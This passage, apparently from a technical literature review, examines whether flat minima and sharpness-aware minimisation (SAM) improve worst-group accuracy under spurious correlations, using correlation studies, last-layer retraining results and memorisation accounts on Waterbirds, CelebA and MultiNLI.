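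The result was different for layer normalisation, which rescales each example's hidden activations to a common length. The flattest solutions again include ones that only memorise, but SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than the final sharpness must have led SAM to that solution. This fits the view that SAM helps for reasons other than flatness, though Wen and colleagues leave open what those reasons are.

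These experiments contain no spurious feature, and the networks are tiny compared with those used on Waterbirds. But memorising units like these can correct a background classifier's mistakes on the exceptions in the training set while having no effect on new exceptions. If such units do not increase sharpness, a flat minimum does not guarantee that a network has learned to recognise birds.

*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* uses the same task and concludes that SAM is unlikely to end at a memorising solution when a simpler one exists. This is hard to reconcile with the failure that Wen and colleagues observed, since both results are for two-layer ReLU networks with biases. The stability theory describes small movements around a minimum that training has already reached, so it may not account for how training gets there.

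## Whether measured flatness predicts accuracy under shift

Wen, Li and Ma constructed equally flat networks that generalise very differently, but such networks may be rare in practice. One can test whether flatness predicts accuracy by measuring how the two correlate across many trained networks. If flat minima protect against spurious features, flatter networks should be more accurate on test data where the spurious correlations no longer hold.

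By 2022, researchers already doubted the link between flatness and accuracy on ordinary test data. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) questioned whether the Hessian's largest eigenvalue should count as a measure of generalisation at all. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared SAM with SWA, the older weight-averaging method behind SWAD, on 42 tasks. SAM did better on most language tasks, and SWA did better on graph data. On a code-summarising task, SWA did better than ordinary training although the largest eigenvalue stayed about the same. Kaddour and colleagues left out domain shift because the SWAD experiments had already compared the two methods there.

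### Measuring sharpness in trained networks

The main study that includes shifted data is by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They mostly used adaptive sharpness, in a worst-case and an average-case version:

$$S_{\max} = \max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|w_i|} L(w+\delta)-L(w), \qquad S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(w+\delta)\big]-L(w)$$

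In the average case, each $\delta_i$ is drawn uniformly from $[-\rho|w_i|, \rho|w_i|]$. Here every weight can change by the full fraction $\rho$ at once, whereas ASAM limits the combined relative change of all weights. The worst-case radii are therefore small. With $\rho = 0.002$, no weight changes by more than 0.2%.

They computed each measure with and without logit normalisation, which divides each example's class scores by their standard deviation so that greater confidence alone cannot lower a network's sharpness.

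For each set of networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues report Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and test error. A positive value means flatter networks tend to make fewer errors. The main sets contain 50 to 72 networks, so the correlation between two unrelated quantities would usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2. They also check a weaker hypothesis, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

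### Image classifiers

One set contained 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different data augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Another set contained a CLIP model and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings, including the learning rate.

The shifted test sets were ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions such as paintings), ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers) and ObjectNet. ObjectNet comes closest to testing for spurious features, because its photographs avoid the usual links between an object and its background or viewpoint. For each measure, the table gives the correlations at the middle of the three radii.

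| Networks | Sharpness measure | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Worst case, normalised | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| From scratch | Worst case, not normalised | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| From scratch | Average case, normalised | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| From scratch | Average case, not normalised | −0.44 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
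| From CLIP | Worst case, normalised | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| From CLIP | Worst case, not normalised | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| From CLIP | Average case, normalised | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| From CLIP | Average case, not normalised | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

For the CLIP networks, every correlation under shift was negative at these radii, so the sharper networks tended to do better. The strongest correlation at any radius was −0.67, on ImageNet-A, where the sharper network had the lower error in more than four out of five pairs. A few correlations turned positive at the largest radius, but none exceeded 0.26.

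The results are less consistent for networks trained from scratch. The correlation between average-case sharpness and error on ImageNet-Sketch is 0.43 with logit normalisation and −0.32 without it, although the networks and their errors are the same. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could argue for either conclusion. Even with the measure that gives positive correlations, Andriushchenko and colleagues found some flat networks with high error on each shifted test set, so the weaker hypothesis failed too.

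Another 54 networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Correlations under shift ranged from −0.33 to −0.51 for normalised worst-case sharpness at the middle radius and were close to zero for the other three measures. These networks generalised better than those trained only on ImageNet despite having higher worst-case sharpness, so differences in training data can evidently matter much more than differences in flatness.

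### Word overlap and HANS

The language experiment is the most relevant to spurious features. It used 50 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. A network can often predict correctly that the second sentence in a MultiNLI pair follows from the first because it repeats the first sentence's words. The HANS dataset tests for this shortcut with pairs such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", where the second sentence doesn't follow despite the overlap.

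Andriushchenko and colleagues used three kinds of pairs on which the shortcut fails. In lexical-overlap pairs, the second sentence rearranges words from the first, as in the example above. In subsequence pairs, the second sentence repeats an unbroken run of words from the first, such as "The pilot laughed" after "The nurse behind the pilot laughed". In constituent pairs, it repeats a complete grammatical unit, such as "The pilot slept" after "If the pilot slept, the nurse left".

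The 50 networks differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on MultiNLI was almost the same, but their error on the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS ranged from about 45% to 95%. HANS has only two labels, so the worst networks did far worse than random guessing. A classifier that relies on the background has similarly low accuracy on images of waterbirds on land, although HANS is a separate dataset, so the test data also come from a somewhat different source than the training data.

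These are the correlations with test error at the middle radius:

| Sharpness measure | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, normalised | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| Worst case, not normalised | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Average case, normalised | −0.37 | −0.48 | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| Average case, not normalised | −0.34 | −0.58 | −0.39 | 0.16 |

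Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the relationship as weak. That is fair for worst-case sharpness, their focus, but the correlation of −0.58 exceeds the magnitude they call reasonably strong. At that value, the sharper network made fewer errors on lexical-overlap pairs in 79% of pairs of networks. Across all measures and radii, 30 of the 36 correlations with error on HANS are negative. The measures overlap heavily, so the 36 results are far from independent, but they do not support the view that flatness protects against this shortcut.

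Overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation for lexical overlap was still −0.48 after logit normalisation. A network that relies on overlap may also compute a simpler function that random changes to the weights disturb less. That would fit Scimeca and colleagues' finding that the loss was flatter around their colour networks than around networks that used harder features. The positive correlations for constituent pairs fit this explanation less well, though both are small.

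### The learning rate as a common cause

The negative correlations for the CLIP networks probably come largely from the learning rate. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate changes CLIP's original features more, and those features work well under shift because CLIP learned them from a much larger dataset. High learning rates also led to flatter networks, so flatness was correlated with higher error under shift, even if it did not cause that error.

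Networks trained from scratch have no pretrained features to lose, and a high learning rate often improves their generalisation. The same link between learning rate and flatness can then produce a positive correlation between flatness and generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and weight decay, like the learning rate, all affect the amount of noise in training. Studies that vary these settings, such as the one by Kwon and colleagues, may therefore be observing one trend several times. The BERT networks avoid this problem because they all used the same settings.

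Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to check whether transformers, large datasets or incomplete training explained the weak results. They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%. The networks differed in learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation and whether they used mixup, which trains on blends of two images.

Among residual networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter ones tended to have lower test error, but this pattern disappeared when all the residual networks were compared together. At the smallest radius, the correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was 0.30 with normalisation and −0.36 without it.

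Four hypothetical networks illustrate how this can happen:

| Network | Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 2 | 6% |
| B | No | 1 | 5% |
| C | Yes | 4 | 4% |
| D | Yes | 3 | 3% |

Within each augmentation setting, the flatter network has the lower error. But augmentation lowers the error and raises the sharpness, so in all four comparisons between settings the sharper network has the lower error. Kendall's correlation between sharpness and error over the four networks is −0.33.

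On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the correlations for residual networks ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 with ordinary sharpness and from −0.62 to 0.24 with adaptive sharpness. Adaptive sharpness corrects for the scale of the weights, but it did not predict accuracy any better here. For the vision transformers, 47 of the 48 combinations of sharpness measure and radius gave a negative correlation on corrupted images.

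The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each coefficient $\beta_j$ is the product of two weights, as in the diagonal networks of Moon and colleagues. With uncorrelated inputs and a suitable scaling of the perturbation, average-case sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the $|\beta_j|$, and worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest $|\beta_j|$.

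A model with coefficients $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ is flatter in the average case than one with $(0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4)$, because its coefficients sum to 1 rather than 1.6. The second model is flatter in the worst case, because its largest coefficient is 0.4 rather than 1. The average-case measure is the better guide if the label depends on one input, and the worst-case measure is better if the label depends on all of them. ASAM's scaling replaces the sum with the sum of squares, which is 1 for the first model and 0.64 for the second, so the second model is then flatter in the average case too.

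### Newer measures of flatness

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the weak results for transformers to the symmetries of attention layers, which adaptive sharpness doesn't fully remove. They report that geodesic sharpness, which accounts for these symmetries, correlates strongly with generalisation in both vision and language transformers. But they aim to predict the gap between training and test performance, not accuracy under shift. A strong correlation can also be negative, in which case sharper networks would generalise better. Residual networks have no attention layers, so attention symmetries don't explain their results on CIFAR-10 either.

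*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives an upper bound on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and reports an association with test performance, but doesn't examine a shift. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) reports on networks trained on CINIC, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and tested on CIFAR, using Hessian measures to choose which epoch's weights to keep. For a residual network, choosing the epoch with the lowest maximum eigenvalue gave 55.4% accuracy, while another criterion based on the eigenvalues gave 56.9%. For a vision transformer, the figures were 56.4% and 56.8%. The gaps are small and the comparison covers only two networks, but the results give no reason to prefer the lowest maximum eigenvalue.

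Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, go beyond correlation. They use relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature of the loss in one layer by the size of that layer's weights. For a layer with a single row of weights $w$, it is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_w)$$

where $H_w$ is the Hessian of the loss in those weights, and a low value means a flat minimum. If one doubles $w$ and halves the layer's inputs, $\|w\|^2$ quadruples and the trace falls to a quarter, so $\kappa$ stays the same.

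Han and colleagues first studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training set and only much later starts to generalise. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, $\kappa$ stayed high during memorisation and dropped steeply around the time generalisation began. To test whether flatness was a cause, they then rewarded sharpness during training. With this reward, a residual network on CIFAR-10 reached only about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% at best without it. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation.

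We can infer little about SAM from this result, because pushing networks towards sharper minima is the opposite of what SAM does. Han and colleagues note that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation. All their test data also came from the training distribution. Their theory requires the training features to be representative of the test data, and they acknowledge that a flat network can fail when this condition does not hold. A test set that consists mostly of waterbirds on land would violate this condition for a network trained on Waterbirds.

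The experiment also changed more than flatness. Instead of $\kappa$ itself, it used an upper bound that is easier to compute. For one example, the bound is

$$B = \|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\big(1-\|p\|^2\big)$$

where $W$ is the final layer's weight matrix, $h$ the vector of features it receives and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. The last factor shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Rewarding a high $B$ therefore also rewards large weights and uncertain predictions, which could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to flatness.

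In September 2026, Opazo tested this intervention on 45 pairs of networks that differed only by a common shift of the rows of $W$, which made $B$ a hundred times as large in one network without changing its predictions. In every pair, a single training step that rewarded $B$ made the two networks' predictions diverge. In five pairs of longer grokking runs, Opazo kept the reported value of $B$ about a hundred times higher in one network without otherwise affecting training, and both networks in each pair began to generalise at the same time. We therefore can't tell from the value of $B$ alone whether a network generalises.

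Opazo did reproduce part of the original finding. On CIFAR-10, rewarding $B$ lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered once the reward stopped. But the networks did not consistently memorise first and generalise later, and the experiments do not settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, $B$ started only 10% to 12% above its smallest value among equivalent networks, and weight decay then moved it closer to that value. The large shifts are therefore a stress test rather than a typical case. These experiments, too, used only ordinary test data.

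### From correlation to the effect of SAM

A correlation across trained networks can differ even in sign from the effect of changing sharpness. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate on a standardised scale, $S$ the sharpness and $E$ the error under shift, and suppose that

$$S = -\eta + u, \qquad E = S + 3\eta$$

where $u$ is variation in sharpness unrelated to the learning rate, and both $\eta$ and $u$ have a variance of 1. In this model, sharpness is harmful. At a fixed learning rate, lowering it by 1 lowers the error by 1. But the slope of $E$ against $S$ across all the networks is

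$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(E,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = 1 + 3\cdot\frac{-1}{2} = -0.5$$

so the flatter networks have higher error on average. The CLIP results could have arisen in this way. The opposite mistake is also possible. If $E = -3\eta$, sharpness has no effect on the error, but the slope is 1.5.

The negative correlations therefore do not show that SAM makes networks less accurate under shift. They do undermine a common argument for SAM, that lowering sharpness will help because flatter networks generally do better. SAM also changes more than sharpness. If Springer and colleagues are right that it balances features, it could help even if flatness has no effect.

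The BERT results are harder to dismiss, because differences in training settings cannot explain them. But sharpness may vary much less between random seeds than it changes under SAM. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Foret and colleagues, SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue from about 24 to 1. Only the CIFAR-10 networks of Andriushchenko and colleagues included any trained with SAM, and their learning rate and other settings also varied. Measuring SAM's effect requires training networks with and without it while holding the other settings fixed.

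### Sharpness within each group

These studies all measure sharpness on the training data as a whole, which can hide a sharp loss in a small group. On ImageNet and MultiNLI, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness on 2,048 training examples in batches of 256. A random sample of that size from Waterbirds would contain about 24 waterbirds on land, or about three per batch.

No published study appears to correlate the sharpness of each group's loss with worst-group accuracy. Such a study would be feasible on Waterbirds, which has group labels, because measuring sharpness takes much less compute than training. It would have to compare networks with the same training settings and correct for confidence, because a network can be confidently wrong about a group and still have low curvature there. Without such a study, the prediction that flatness within every group protects the smallest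 one remains untested, and the HANS results are the closest evidence.

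## Whether better features make the classifier rely less on the spurious one

Springer and colleagues found that probes decoded both the bird and the background more accurately from networks trained with SAM than from those trained with SGD. But probes only measure what information a network encodes, and worst-group accuracy depends on how the network's own final layer uses that information.

### Encoding a feature and using it

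Suppose a network reduces every Waterbirds image to two numbers. The first, $b$, is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second, $s$, is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The final layer predicts "waterbird" when $b + 3s$ is positive.

| Group | $b$ | $s$ | $b + 3s$ | Classifier | Probe for the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 4 | Right | Right |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | −2 | Wrong | Right |
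| Landbird on water | −1 | 1 | 2 | Wrong | Right |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −4 | Right | Right |

The probe uses $b$ and is always right, while the classifier relies on the background and misclassifies every image in the two small groups. Strengthening the bird feature may not help. If $b$ were 2 instead of 1, the output for a waterbird on land would rise from −2 to −1, which is still wrong. Lowering the weight on $s$ from 3 to 0.5 would fix every error without changing the features. In real training the final layer adapts to the features, so a clearer bird feature might also get a larger weight.

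Networks trained on Waterbirds come close to this additive form. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* found that a network's class score for a whole image was approximately the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

### How much retraining the last layer recovers

The same paper reports worst-group accuracies for networks trained on several versions of Waterbirds and tested on both the usual images and birds against a plain grey background.

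| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background agree in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Bird and background agree in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Bird and background agree in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background was removed, the networks recognised birds almost equally well, regardless of how misleading their training backgrounds had been. Even the network that had seen no exceptions reached 94.0%. The last row shows that an unfamiliar background can also reduce accuracy by itself, since that network had no background to rely on during training.

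Retraining the last layer on a held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. On a version of MNIST where colour matched the label in 99.5% of the training images, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. The features therefore contained much of the information that the original classifiers did not use.

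However, on Waterbirds most of that information comes from pretraining. All these Waterbirds and CelebA networks started from ImageNet weights. A network with ImageNet features reached 88.7% when only a new last layer was trained on Waterbirds images. A network trained from random weights reached 6.9%, and only 53.9% after its last layer was retrained. CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training itself learns the core feature, because there the same retraining took a network trained from random weights from 39.8% to 85.0%.

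The paper also used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier could decode the other half from the network's features with nearly the best achievable accuracy. When the digit always matched and the other half was a photograph, decoding was only about as accurate as the 61.4% achieved with features from a network trained on digits alone. So if the spurious feature is much easier to learn and has no exceptions, the network may hardly learn the core feature, and retraining the last layer can't recover it.

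Retraining the last layer also doesn't always stop the classifier from relying on the spurious feature, even when the network has learned useful features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

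### Group DRO and regularisation change the last layer most

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. If group DRO learned better features than ERM, it should still have higher worst-group accuracy after both networks' last layers are retrained. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with group DRO stopped at its best validation result.

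| Dataset | ERM | ERM, retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Before retraining, group DRO leads ERM by 6 to 47 points. Afterwards, its largest lead is 1.7 points, and ERM is ahead on two datasets. Group DRO's advantage therefore comes mostly from how its last layer weights the features.

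Strong regularisation had a similar effect. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting, but the highest afterwards. Weight decay had reduced the last layer's reliance on gender without improving the features. It seemed necessary for good features on only one of the four image datasets, a set of satellite photographs. On MultiNLI, very strong weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy after retraining from 73.8% to 66.0% and raised the accuracy of decoding the negation words from 83.6% to 94.4%. Data augmentation was also unnecessary on most of the image datasets, although one method, AugMix, gave small gains.

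Better features can nevertheless help without any retraining. On MultiNLI, replacing BERT with DeBERTa-Large, a larger and stronger language model, made the classifier less dependent on negation words. Average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.2% and worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 81.2%, narrowing the gap from 16 points to 9. But on CelebA, a better starting model did little to reduce the reliance on gender. The networks with the highest average accuracy had worst-group accuracies of only 40% to 50%, even though retraining could bring a strong network to 92.2%.

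### Do these results conflict with SAM's probe gains?

Izmailov and colleagues tested weight decay and data augmentation but not SAM, so their results don't directly contradict those of Springer and colleagues. But the figures from Izmailov and colleagues suggest that SAM had more room for improvement in Springer and colleagues' experiments than it would have had in theirs.

After ordinary training and a new last layer, Izmailov and colleagues' network misclassified about 9% of the images in its worst Waterbirds group, so its average error on any mixture of the groups can't be higher than that. Springer and colleagues' SGD network had a probe error of 11.7% for the bird, and SAM reduced it to 7.8%. SAM may therefore have brought a weaker network to roughly the level that a stronger one reaches without it. The gap is smaller on CelebA, where Izmailov and colleagues' network had a worst-group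 error of 10.6% and the SGD network had a probe error of 10.9%.

Springer and colleagues used a smaller network (ResNet-18) than Izmailov and colleagues (ResNet-50). Image size could also matter, because Izmailov and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the bird, which fills only a small part of the picture, would be harder to identify at lower resolutions. Izmailov and colleagues used one fixed learning rate for ERM on all the image datasets, whereas Springer and colleagues tuned theirs and tried more settings for SAM than for SGD. The data used to fit the final linear classifier may also differ. Settling the matter would require training the larger network with SAM, giving SGD an equal tuning budget and comparing the two after last-layer retraining.

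Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. This trend was across different architectures and kinds of pretraining, so it may not hold when only the optimiser changes. SAM usually raises average accuracy, but that does not necessarily mean it improves the core feature as well. Izmailov and colleagues also warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning, because pretrained networks already do so well on it.

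### Why a classifier ignores a feature it has

Even if SAM improves the features, something must still make the last layer use them. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that memorisation removes the training signal for this. Once a network has memorised the exceptions to the spurious correlation, its training loss is near zero, and relying on the core feature would barely reduce it further.

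They study a linear model with three kinds of input: a core feature that follows the label, a spurious feature that agrees with the label in most training examples and half of the test examples, and random inputs specific to each example, like the arrangement of leaves in one photograph. In their illustration, the spurious feature matches the label in 90% of training examples, and they scale it up by a factor of five so the model learns it faster.

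Without example-specific inputs, the model first learns the spurious feature and then has to switch to the core feature to fit the exceptions. If it can use example-specific inputs to memorise the exceptions, it keeps the spurious feature. Bayat and colleagues prove both outcomes in the limit of many examples and a very small penalty on the weights. The model fits the training set perfectly in both cases, but on new examples it is almost always right in the first and almost always predicts the label indicated by the spurious feature in the second. The second result requires many example-specific inputs and a sufficiently large spurious feature.

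A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let the core feature have size 1 and the spurious feature size 5, and let the model produce an output of 1 for the correct label on every training example. If the core feature contributes $c$ to this output on ordinary examples, the spurious feature contributes $1-c$. On an exception the spurious feature counts against the label, so memorisation must supply the missing $2(1-c)$. With $k$ exceptions whose example-specific inputs have squared length $D$ and do not overlap, the squared length of the weight vector is

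$$c^2 + \frac{(1-c)^2}{25} + \frac{4k(1-c)^2}{D}$$

A small penalty on the weights selects the $c$ that minimises this. For $k = 10$ and $D = 1{,}000$, the best $c$ is about 0.07. The output on a new exception is then $c - (1-c) = -0.85$, which is wrong. The model gets new exceptions right only if the training set has more than 240 exceptions, because memorising them then adds more to the penalty than using the core feature does.

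In this example, the core feature is a separate input, so the model "encodes" it perfectly from the start. The example therefore describes a last layer, and it may explain another result about retraining. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* also retrained the last layer on group-balanced training images, which the network had already fitted. On CelebA, this gave 80.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.3% when the layer was retrained on held-out images, although the training set has 1,387 blond men and the validation set only 182. If the features of the training images still contain memorised details, the new layer can use those details again instead of hair colour.

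Bayat and colleagues' remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), uses predictions from networks that did not train on the example. It corrects the predicted probabilities for systematic errors and adds their logarithms to the main network's class scores during training. If the held-out prediction for a waterbird on land is 10% "waterbird" and 90% "landbird", the addition lowers the "waterbird" score by 2.2 relative to "landbird", and the main network has to make up the difference. For a typical waterbird on water, the addition favours the correct label, so the network gains little from learning the background again.

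Using group labels only to select the model, MAT reached worst-group accuracies of 88.1% on Waterbirds, 90.5% on CelebA, 74.6% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments, compared with 86.5%, 88.3%, 73.4% and 73.8% for Group DRO. These results fit the memorisation account but don't establish it, because MAT also makes the network concentrate on rare examples, as Just Train Twice does.

Bayat and colleagues also estimated self-influence, which is how much the predicted probability of an example's correct label depends on having that example in the training set. In the ERM network, it was higher for the small Waterbirds groups than for the large ones. With MAT, it was lower overall and similar across groups. But self-influence largely measures the gap between training and test accuracy. In Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network, that gap was 40 points for the worst group, so leaving an image from that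 group out of training would lower the chance of classifying it correctly by about 40 points on average.

### If minority images resemble atypical ones

Bayat and colleagues did not test SAM, but Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) did in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*. They concluded that SAM memorises more than SGD, but in a useful way. They started with privacy attacks, which are used to infer whether a given example was in a network's training set. On CIFAR-100, an attack based on the network's confidence was right 77.2% of the time for SGD and 79.1% for SAM, although SAM had higher test accuracy (81.6% compared with 80.3%).

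To explain this, Kim and colleagues gave each CIFAR-100 training image a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model classifies the image correctly when trained with it minus the probability when trained without it. Fewer images had very low scores under SAM than under SGD, and the difference was not concentrated among the highest scores, where Kim and colleagues expect to find noise. The tiger images that SAM memorised more than SGD did included close-ups of heads and tigers in water. They interpret these as rare but legitimate patterns that help the model classify similar test images.

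They also sorted the test images by how evenly the training images influenced each prediction. SAM's gain over SGD was largest on atypical images, such as a white tiger, whose predictions depend on a few training examples. SGD did very slightly better on the most typical fifth.

The result for test images is the more convincing of the two. Averaged over the training set, the memorisation score is training accuracy minus accuracy on the same images when they are left out of training. This held-out accuracy should be close to test accuracy, so SAM can have a higher average score and higher test accuracy than SGD only if its gain in training accuracy is larger than its gain in test accuracy. Kim and colleagues computed the SAM scores themselves but took the SGD scores from an earlier public release, so differences in the training set-up may account for part of the increase in score.

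Waterbirds on land differ from white tigers, so the reason to expect SAM to improve accuracy on white tigers may not apply to them. A white tiger requires the network to learn an additional pattern. A gull in a forest has the same shape as a gull at sea, so the network instead has to stop relying on the background. Learning "gull in a forest" as a separate pattern would still help on new images of gulls in forests, but it would not make the classifier rely less on backgrounds in general.

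Kim and colleagues' theoretical explanation doesn't distinguish the core feature from the spurious one either. They model SAM as a penalty on large outputs for unseen data and suggest that this discourages heavy reliance on a majority feature. But a model that outputs 1 or −1 has the same output variance whether it uses the bird or the background, so the penalty doesn't favour either feature.

### If minority images resemble mislabelled ones

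SAM's resistance to wrong labels could also make it slow to learn from minority images.

The logistic loss shows how this could happen. An image's margin is the score for its correct label minus the score for the other label. Suppose the 95% of images where bird and background agree have a margin of 3 and the 5% that are exceptions have a margin of −3. Each image where they agree then has a weight of 0.047 in the gradient, and each exception has a weight of 0.953, so the exceptions supply 51% of the total weight. If SAM computes the perturbation separately for each image, it lowers every margin. If every margin falls by 1, the weights become 0.119 and 0.982, and the exceptions' share drops to 30%.

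This would help if the exceptions had wrong labels, because the correctly labelled images would keep more influence, but on Waterbirds it gives the background more influence. The calculation applies only to very small batches and only to changes in the final score. With larger batches, the exceptions can determine the direction of the perturbation, and in deep networks SAM also changes how the earlier layers learn.

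Slower learning from exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, need not lower final worst-group accuracy, and could even raise it if Bayat and colleagues are right. Mislabelled images share no useful pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one, whereas images of waterbirds on land have the bird in common. If SAM makes memorisation harder and training continues, the loss on these images stays high until the network uses the bird to classify them.

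| What SAM does with minority images | Expected worst-group accuracy | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Learns them as rare but legitimate patterns | Higher | SAM on atypical CIFAR-100 images |
| Treats them as label noise and never fits them | Lower | SAM on CIFAR-10 with random labels |
| Cannot memorise them and has to learn the core feature | Higher | ERM and MAT on Waterbirds, without SAM |

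None of these tests measured how SAM treats the minority groups of a dataset with a spurious feature. Springer and colleagues come closest by measuring example weights on Waterbirds, but their measurement doesn't show how much weight each group received. Tracking training and test accuracy on waterbirds on land under SGD and SAM could distinguish the three accounts. If SAM treats these images as noise, both accuracies should stay low. If it learns them as rare patterns, both should rise, but accuracy should stay low on birds against kinds of background absent from training. If it has to learn the core feature, accuracy should rise on those backgrounds too.

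## What SAM, ASAM and group-aware variants do to worst-group accuracy

Few papers report how SAM or ASAM changes worst-group accuracy. Most of the published figures come from two papers that propose their own sharpness-aware methods and use SAM or ASAM as baselines.

### SAM and ASAM without group labels

Ji, Moon and colleagues (2025) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA in *Achieving Distributional Robustness with Group-Wise Flat Minima*. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations for the worst group.

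| Dataset | Measure | ERM | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 77.1 ± 2.4% | 78.5 ± 1.0% | 63.2 ± 1.1% |
| Waterbirds | Average | 89.2% | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 46.5 ± 3.1% | 50.2 ± 5.8% | 48.8 ± 5.6% |
| CelebA | Average | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.6% |

Worst-group accuracy was 1.4 and 3.7 points higher with SAM, but the standard errors of these differences are about 1.5 and 3.8 points, so SAM may have had no effect.

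ASAM's drop of 13.9 points on Waterbirds is far too large to be chance, but it probably has little to do with flatness. Ji and colleagues set the radius to 0.05 for every sharpness-aware method, which is normal for SAM, but Kwon and colleagues used 0.5 to 1.0 for ASAM. With such a small radius, ASAM should behave much like ERM, so some other difference between the runs may have caused the drop.

Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the Waterbirds figure for SAM. Ji and colleagues report an "equal opportunity" score of 0.31 for ERM and 0.41 for SAM. This score normally means the difference in accuracy between two groups with the same label. If the gap is 41 points, the lower accuracy can't exceed 59%, yet the table gives 78.5% for the worst group. Either the score has an unusual definition or it comes from different networks.

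Ji and colleagues also tested SAM on a coloured version of MNIST, where the task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9 and colour is the spurious feature. When colour matched the label in 90%, 95% and 99% of the training images, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 92.4%, 86.4% and 41.8%. SAM's was lower each time, at 91.0%, 86.0% and 38.0%. Only the last difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

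The second source is *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, which compares ASAM with ERM but leaves out ordinary SAM. Its experiments used a ResNet-50 for images and DistilBERT, a small language model, for CivilComments. The MultiNLI figures appear only in an earlier version of the paper, which reports three random seeds. The last column repeats the ERM results of Liu and colleagues, who tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy.

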